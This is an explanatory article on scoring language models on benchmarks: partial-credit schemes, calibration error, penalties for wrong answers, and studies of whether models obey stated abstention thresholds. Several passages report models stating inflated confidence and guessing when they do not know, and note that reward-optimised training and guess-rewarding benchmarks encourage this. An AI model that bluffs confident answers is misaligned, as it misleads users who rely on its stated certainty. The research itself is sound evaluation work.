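Poizner and colleagues tested the idea on 507 students, controlling what they knew about obscure subjects, such as Kentucky rifles, with fact sheets that let them rule out one, two, three or four of the five options for each question. One group picked an answer, another ranked the options, and a third gave probabilities. Probabilities should in theory have measured the students' knowledge perfectly, but they were about as reliable as rankings, even after the researchers dropped two students who had misunderstood the method or not cooperated. An ordinary test would have needed 63% more questions to match their reliability.

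### Answering until correct

Under the fourth scheme, test-takers who choose a wrong option learn that it is wrong and try again. The score is (r − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options at the start and r is the number left when they pick the right one. With four options, a correct answer earns 1 point on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the last. Slepkov and Godfrey (2019), in *Partial Credit in Answer-Until-Correct Multiple-Choice Tests Deployed in a Classroom Setting*, report that such tests improve learning and make partial credit easy to give, but that teachers have rarely used them.

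Blind guessers average half the points regardless of the number of options, so raw scores look high. But the scores still distinguish someone whose second choice is right from someone who reaches the answer only on their last.

The table shows what the three models would score if each used its own probabilities to follow the best strategy under each scheme. It assumes that model C assigns a probability of 0.7 to its top option and 0.1 to each of the others.

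| Scheme (maximum 100) | Model A: knows 60, guesses blindly on 40 | Model B: knows 40, narrows 60 to two options | Model C: 0.7 chance on every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Elimination | 73 | 80 | 70 |
| Elimination with penalty | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Confidence marking | 63 | 50 | 27 |
| Brier score | 85 | 85 | 76 |
| Logarithmic score | 76 | 82 | 59 |
| Answering until correct | 80 | 90 | 80 |

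Model B does best under schemes that give credit for ruling out distractors. Confidence marking puts model A ahead because it gives little credit for answers with a 50% chance of being right. Choosing a scheme therefore involves deciding how much partial knowledge is worth. Experiments on students have not settled which scheme is best. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) compared seven methods in four subjects and found none that was best throughout. More able students were better judges of what they knew, so they gained more from these methods.

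### Six schemes and 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* compared accuracy with six alternatives: the penalty from the correction for guessing, the two versions of elimination, confidence marking, probabilities for every option, and answering until correct. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA and explained each scheme's scoring in the prompt. They also measured how much rankings moved when they made three changes to the ordinary test that should not matter.

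| Change to the ordinary test | Rank correlation with accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Confidence marking | 0.95 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| Probabilities for every option | 0.86 |
| Answering until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination (either version) | 0.80 |

Confidence marking, like the penalty for wrong answers, barely changed the rankings, probably because most models rarely abstained or reported low confidence on ARC and MMLU. If every model always chose level 3, a model with accuracy a would have an average confidence mark of 9a − 6, which ranks models exactly as accuracy does. On the harder SuperGPQA questions, models abstained more and reported less confidence. Elimination, probabilities and answering until correct changed the rankings more than confidence marking did.

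The ARC correlations call for some caution, because 25 of the 31 models had accuracies between 94.0% and 98.1%, so a small change in score could move a model several places. But some score changes were large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first with 98.1% accuracy and came 18th under simple elimination, with 90.4%.

The researchers also compared the rankings with the LLM Arena leaderboard. The ranking from answering until correct agreed best with it overall. In a follow-up on ARC with a subset of the models, answering until correct had a correlation of 0.86 with users' preferences, compared with 0.79 for accuracy. Asking models to reflect once on their first answer had a higher correlation, at 0.89. This suggests that users like models that can correct themselves, but it is not evidence that answering until correct measures knowledge better. Answering until correct also takes much more computation.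 The median model processed about 46,000 tokens of input on SuperGPQA, compared with 1,600 for the ordinary test, and the researchers left out three models that would have needed up to a week.

Using several schemes on the same questions can reveal contradictions, such as when a model eliminates the option it chose on the ordinary test or gives another option a higher probability. Larger models and those that reason before answering generally contradicted themselves less. A contradiction could mean that the original answer was a guess, but it could also reflect confusion about the new instructions or random variation, since each result comes from a single run.

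### Scores that depend on following instructions

Confusion about the instructions is a serious problem for these schemes. A model could always match its ordinary accuracy under simple elimination by crossing out everything except the answer it would have picked. Yet 30 of the 31 models scored lower under elimination than on ordinary MMLU, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 75.4% to 14.2%. The researchers describe Llama models as reluctant to eliminate options, which is a trait of how they respond to the task and is weak evidence of what they know.

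The same model scored 0.002 on MMLU when it had to give probabilities. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain this, because spreading probability evenly over four options earns 0.625 on a Brier scale from 0 to 1. The model must have been almost certain of a wrong option on nearly every question or, more plausibly, given answers that the scoring program could not use.

Command R7B, by contrast, had the lowest accuracy on SuperGPQA, 15.3%, but ranked 12th when scored on its probabilities, with 0.529. GPT-4.1, with an accuracy of 39.4%, scored 0.463. Spreading probability evenly over ten options would earn 0.55, more than 22 of the 31 models scored. Command R7B may therefore have done well simply by spreading its probabilities widely. That is sensible when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, but Command R7B might do it regardless of the question.

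When models answered each question until correct, nine of the 28 that finished SuperGPQA scored below 50%, the score expected from blind guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* found that some weaker models, such as GPT-5 Nano, often repeated an answer after being told it was wrong. A model that does this loses points regardless of what it knows about the other options.

### Can stated confidence be trusted?

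Under a proper scoring rule, a language model gets its best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly, but it does not necessarily do so, even when the prompt explains this. Its stated confidence is more text that it has learned to produce. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites evidence that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training that optimises a reward tends to inflate it. In the paper's own test of six frontier models on one task, five models' stated confidence did not help predict whether their answers were right. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence was mostly an indication of which model had answered.

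Other tests had more encouraging results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled 10%. However, in about 71% of pairs of one conjecture it settled and one it did not, it had given the settled one the higher probability. Inflated confidence can therefore still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, and testers can correct the inflation if they know its size.

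How overconfident models are depends on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as questions became harder, because stated confidence fell less than accuracy did. On one task, where an answer could be up to 20 years off and still count as correct, models were underconfident: they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. A correction based on easy questions would make stated confidence less accurate on hard ones.

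In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions and scored the probability each model gave that its chosen answer was right. The score was the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A blind guesser who always gives 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the blind guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

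Fifty of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The strongest models usually gave their confidence as 25% but were right far more often than that. The prompt asking for a probability had described 25 as the baseline for random guessing, so the models may have been repeating that number to mean "I don't know". They evidently had partial knowledge or could use hints in the options, but their stated confidence did not reflect this.

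A model can be well calibrated and still know little. The blind guesser who always gives 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. So are models A, B and C in the table above, although their Brier scores (the average squared differences) are 0.075, 0.15 and 0.21. These scores differ because the Brier score also rewards a model for telling right answers from wrong ones, which a measure of calibration alone does not.

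### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts, 24% of them multiple choice. Its leaderboard reports calibration error as well as accuracy. To measure calibration error, testers group answers by the model's stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The leaderboard's figure is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more.

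The table combines the top three results on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026, the top result on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page from August 2025, and results for three models from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), which uses Scale's data from February. The last column gives each model's share of wrong answers for comparison, because a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error roughly equal to that share.

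| Result | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third, November 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| First, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |

When the benchmark first appeared, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. Calibration errors have since fallen a lot, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. The leading model in November 2026 has a lower calibration error than the leader of August 2025, but its error is closer to what it would get by always claiming to be certain. The second-placed model is the clearest exception, with an error of 20 at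 an accuracy of 46.5%.

The Center for AI Safety, which created the benchmark with Scale AI, uses miscalibration on it as one of six tests in its Risk Index, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. But the way the organisers chose the questions probably exaggerates miscalibration. They accepted only questions that several frontier models had answered wrongly or, for multiple-choice questions, no better than chance. This favours questions that trigger misconceptions, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions could look overconfident here. Errors in the answer key also make justified confidence look like overconfidence. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The Center for AI Safety has since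 been correcting the questions in a separate version of the test.

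## How should a test score a model that may decline to answer?

The schemes in the previous section require more from a model than an answer. A simpler approach lets the model either answer or decline, and deducts points for wrong answers. It doesn't need stated probabilities, which models often inflate, but someone has to decide how many points to deduct for each wrong answer.

### Why accuracy encourages guessing

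Accuracy scoring gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know." If a tester asks for a stranger's birthday, a model that names a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so under this scoring a model should always guess.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations persist largely because benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer. They prove that when every reply earns either 0 or 1 and declining earns 0, declining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser gets the higher accuracy, so developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks will tend to produce guessers. Nature published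 a later version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*.

The errors begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but ordinary benchmarks give developers little reason to do that. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that no model will reach 100% accuracy because some real questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

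Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its marking guidelines suggest that "I don't know" could get a lower rating than a fair reply containing a hallucination.

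### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. A tester who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t).

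| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if p = 0.25 | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.5 | −3 | −1 |

A penalty of 1/3 is the standard correction for guessing on four-option questions, and its threshold equals the chance level. Discouraging a model from guessing between two remaining options takes a penalty above 1. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

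Some exams give partial credit for a blank instead of deducting points for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a blank earns b points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than b. A test that gives 0.75 points for a blank therefore sets the same threshold as one that gives nothing for a blank and deducts 3 points for a wrong answer.

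In 1970, C. K. Chow published an analysis of this rule for recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, that could reject a case instead of risking an error. Under Chow's rule, the machine accepts the most probable reading only if its probability reaches a cut-off, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. If a correct reading gains 1, an error loses L and a rejection scores 0, the cut-off is L/(1 + L). The rule also gives the lowest error rate for any rejection rate, provided the machine's probabilities are right.

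The three models from the first section show what happens when a model follows this rule. Of 100 answers, model A knows 60 and guesses blindly on the rest, model B knows 40 and guesses between two options on the rest, and model C has a 0.7 chance of getting each one right.

| Penalty L | Any of the three, answering everything | Model A, declining below the threshold | Model B, declining below the threshold | Model C, declining below the threshold |
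|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | −200 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3 or more, models A and B each score the number of answers they know. Model C declines every question and scores zero, although 70% of its answers would have been right. Someone who needs to be 75% sure couldn't use any of those answers, but someone who needs to be only 60% sure could use all of them.

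### Stating the penalty in the prompt

These calculations assume that the model is told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, tests with the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the prompt. For example, the instructions could be to answer only if more than 75% confident, since a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With a confidence threshold of zero, the instruction would be to give a best guess, as in an ordinary exam. Several large exams for people, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, already have a published penalty for wrong answers.

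Earlier hallucination tests mostly penalised errors without telling the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues object that this favours cautious models when the penalty is high and models that guess more when it is low, so developers will never agree on the right value. If the prompt states the penalty, a model can adjust how readily it answers, and a single model could be the best at every setting. The exact penalties then matter less, and testers could even choose them at random.

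The researchers also want these instructions in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests have had little influence. They note that the 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, described such tests as struggling to become widely adopted. If a model scores well on one hallucination test but loses points on nine other benchmarks for declining to answer, its developer still has a reason to train it to guess.

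Running the same questions at several thresholds also shows whether a model adjusts properly. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability. It does, however, use the same incentive as the Brier score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which gives the same threshold as before. If a model answers a question at every threshold up to r and declines above that, its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is r − r²/2 if its answer is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. With a probability p of being right, it can expect

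pr − r²/2,

which is highest when r = p. The model does best by declining exactly when the threshold exceeds its real chance of being right.

Grading each reply as correct, wrong or declined is still crude. A model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant, and this grading penalizes a small error as much as a serious falsehood.

The Nature article adds a more practical reservation, that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could decline properly when the prompt mentions 75% and still guess when someone simply asks a question. Asking it to answer only if it knows may not be enough. In an example from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was given that instruction with a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Whether models obey an explicit threshold has to be tested by experiment, which the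 next section covers.

### A consistency check on SimpleQA

The Nature article also reports an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, the researchers gave four frontier models different instructions about declining to answer and marked the replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt.

They also tried a simple method that compares two answers to the same question and declines if they differ. DeepSeek-V3 would have declined the birthday question under this method, because it gave three different dates. The method lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring but raised scores when the prompt stated a penalty.

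Having a model answer each question twice and decline when its answers differ can lower its accuracy but raise its score on a test that penalizes wrong answers. Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 answers and, on each of the other 60, picks at random from ten plausible answers, one of which is right. Without the check, it gets 46 right and 54 wrong on average. With the check, two random picks agree only a tenth of the time, so the model keeps about 6 of its 60 guesses, with 0.6 right and 5.4 wrong on average. Its accuracy falls from 46% to 40.6%, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score rises from −116 to about 24. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removes nine tenths of the errors.

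Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have outscored them with a zero. A negative score means that a model gave fewer than L right answers for every wrong one, which puts its accuracy on the questions it answered below the threshold. That threshold is 75% at a penalty of 3 and 90% at a penalty of 9.

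### Net score and hallucination rate

One widely used benchmark already deducts points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones, and the researchers used frontier models' results to keep the set difficult. Models must answer from memory, without searching. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. This instruction is vaguer than a stated penalty.

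A second language model puts each reply into one of four groups. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these groups, the three main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a),

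accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so it is positive if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including those where the model declined to answer. It is therefore different from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

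When all three measures are percentages, the net score equals accuracy minus the hallucination rate times the share of questions the model did not get right. One measure can therefore be calculated from the other two, as in the last column of this table of results from November 2025. Only the score for Claude 4.1 Opus comes directly from the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
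|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | About −10 |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score, because it guessed on most of what it didn't know. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The most cautious real model at the time attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

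Scores have risen a lot since then. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists a top net score of 44, for GPT-6 Astra, and a top accuracy of 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the improvement comes from better decisions about when to answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, whereas declining more often would by itself have lowered accuracy by removing some lucky right answers.

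In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version drops questions that had become too easy and the 600 that had been public, corrects some errors and adds new questions. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to only about 5% of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its accuracy can't be much above 48%,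 since it isn't among the top three on net score.

### A hallucination rate of 1%

A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that it declined the vast majority of the questions and had a net score of −1. The hallucination rate and net score together imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

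On the model's download page, a user asked whether its hallucination rate was a mistake and called the model almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a low rate by refusing often, and that people should read it together with the answer rate and accuracy.

Declining was still the right choice for this model, because a user is better off with no answer than with a false one. Other models of about its size scored between −70 and −89 because they guessed at questions far too hard for them. The hallucination rate and the net score both reflect the benefit of declining, but neither alone shows that the model knows almost nothing.

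A leaderboard can make the problem worse by the way it combines these measures. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) separately in its Intelligence Index, with weights of 10% and 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for non-hallucination. A model that answered every question, with no partially correct answers, would need 50% accuracy to get the same 5 points.

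The hallucination rate can also mislead readers about how far to trust the answers a model does give. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenBMB's larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the original questions and answered 8% of the full set correctly, for a net score of −12. Its hallucination rate was a fairly low 22%, but roughly 70% of its answers were wrong. On the new questions, Claude Fable 5.1 has an implied hallucination rate of about 69%, but only about a quarter of its answers are wrong, because it answers so many of the questions correctly.

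Reporting both coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and the error rate among those answers would show how models differ. MiniCPM5-2B answers 29% of questions and is usually wrong when it does, while Fable 5.1 answers about 90% and is usually right. A model can easily raise its coverage by answering everything, or lower its error rate by answering only the easiest questions. Improving both is much harder unless the model knows more or judges better which of its answers are right.

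### Who should set the penalty

Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1 so that a wrong answer cancels a right one. This penalty is easy to understand, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than that, and a wrong film recommendation much less. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

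The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis argued in its launch post for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding. This conflicts with the proposal to add penalties to SWE-bench. The penalty should be low if a programmer tests every patch before using it, because a failed attempt then wastes only a little time, and high if nobody checks the patch.

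The people who will rely on the answers are therefore better placed to choose the penalty than the test's writers. Testers can publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers so that anyone can calculate a score for any penalty. The next table shows such scores for two models on version 1.1, using the approximate shares worked out above.

| Penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
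|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1/3 | 57 | 61 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty is larger. But both models answered under only one set of instructions. If the prompt had stated a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.1 might have declined many of the questions it got wrong. A fair comparison at that penalty would therefore require a new test that states it in the prompt.

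A heavy penalty for wrong answers also makes mistakes in the answer key do more damage to scores. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer gets the penalty instead of the point it should have earned. With a penalty of 9 points, each such mistake lowers the model's score by 10. On a 100-question test with three mistakes in the key, a model that answered everything correctly would score 70.

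## Do models guess less when told that errors cost points?

Stating a penalty in the prompt makes a difference only if the model acts on it. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), this requires a model that will reply "I don't know", has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold the penalty implies.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model does all this. The model may decline most questions at any threshold just because the prompt mentions declining.

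### A test of whether a model obeys the threshold

Testers can't observe a model's estimate directly, but they can check whether its decisions are consistent across thresholds. A model that puts its chance of being right at 0.6 should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and decline when it is 0.75 or 0.9. A consistent model never answers a question at a higher threshold after declining it at a lower one, so its coverage can't rise as the threshold rises. Coverage alone can hide inconsistent decisions, because a model could decline ten questions at 0.5 and ten different ones at 0.9.

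Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that declines every question or answers every question also passes. The test also assumes that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's estimate.

In November 2026, Moon applied it to 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon instructed the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below the threshold. In some prompts, Moon added a line instructing the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

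| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. At 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

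Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of a checkpoint's questions had reversals that no obedient model with fixed estimates could produce, and the worst checkpoint had them on 40%. Reversals were much rarer with the line, but only because the models declined almost every question. Declining that often would be obedient if the models estimated their chance of being right at below 0.5 on almost every question, but those estimates would be far too low.

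All 12 checkpoints scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, so they would have done better by declining every question. This was partly because of their low accuracy, which was only 35–61% when they had to answer every question. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above zero under the stated rule, yet its abstention rate stayed between 36% and 40% at all three thresholds. A model's score alone therefore doesn't show whether it follows the threshold.

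### Giving the model its chance of being right

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer and a statement such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", followed by the scoring rule. The model then had to choose whether to submit the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should submit when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9.

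Moon measured how much less likely the models were to submit an answer when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. To isolate the effect of the rule, Moon took the drop in cases where the right decision changes and subtracted the drop in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. When the prompt described the same choice without a question or answer, they averaged 0.182. The result is less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the number in the prompt.

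An earlier study found a similar gap in larger models. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from GPQA under a rule that took off a point for a wrong answer and gave nothing for a right one. Answering could never raise a model's score, but the models declined only 6–42% of the questions. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, the models declined 93–99% of the time. The models could evidently work out that declining was best, but often failed to do so when they also had a question to answer.

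Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05 per question, close to the zero it would get by always declining. But the separate prompts also made models decline questions when guessing would have raised their expected score. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, average scores across the six models fell slightly.

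Even models that can apply a threshold to a given probability may barely respond to it on ordinary questions. Two other models that Moon tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more strongly when the prompt supplied the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

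Testers can also decide for the model whether to answer. Moon had each checkpoint give its best answer, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Moon used questions with known answers to convert these probabilities into realistic chances of being right. A program then kept an answer only if its chance of being right exceeded the threshold.

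Coverage can't rise with the threshold under this method, because the program applies the rule exactly. The program kept answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, all 12 checkpoints scored higher than they did with the "I abstain" line. At 0.75, there was no clear difference in scores.

The method depends on fitting the conversion on suitable questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the program kept 29% of the answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had always declined. The conversion probably overestimated how often the models were right. Fitting it on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, which hurt the score less.

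Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had a similar problem with a more elaborate filter. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgement, the trained filter raised coverage from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate among the answers it let through from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another question set, the model still scored below zero with the trained filter.

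### Penalties and rewards in larger models

Penalties often have little effect on larger models too. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA. The models were asked to maximise their expected score, with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each wrong answer. They typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, with little change as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% certain. A model that answers everything and gets 90% right would lose an average of 9.1 points per question.

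*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards, all ten scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. None scored above zero, because overconfident answers still passed the threshold.

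Rewards for declining can have more effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA and told it the payoffs, which they varied. Whenever it declined, they had it give its best guess, to see which withheld answers would have been right. The table adds how certain the model must be to justify answering under each set of payoffs.

| Points for a right answer | Points for a wrong answer | Points for declining | Certainty needed to answer | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
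|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Answering never pays | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini decline almost everything, but its behaviour barely changed. A 40-point reward for declining had a large effect, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers, each earning 1 point instead of the 40 it would have earned by declining. It seems to have reacted to the prominent reward without calculating which choice would score more.

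This may seem to conflict with Moon's results, because Moon's prompts also rewarded declining, and raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 points had little effect. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards declining at all matters more than the size of the reward.

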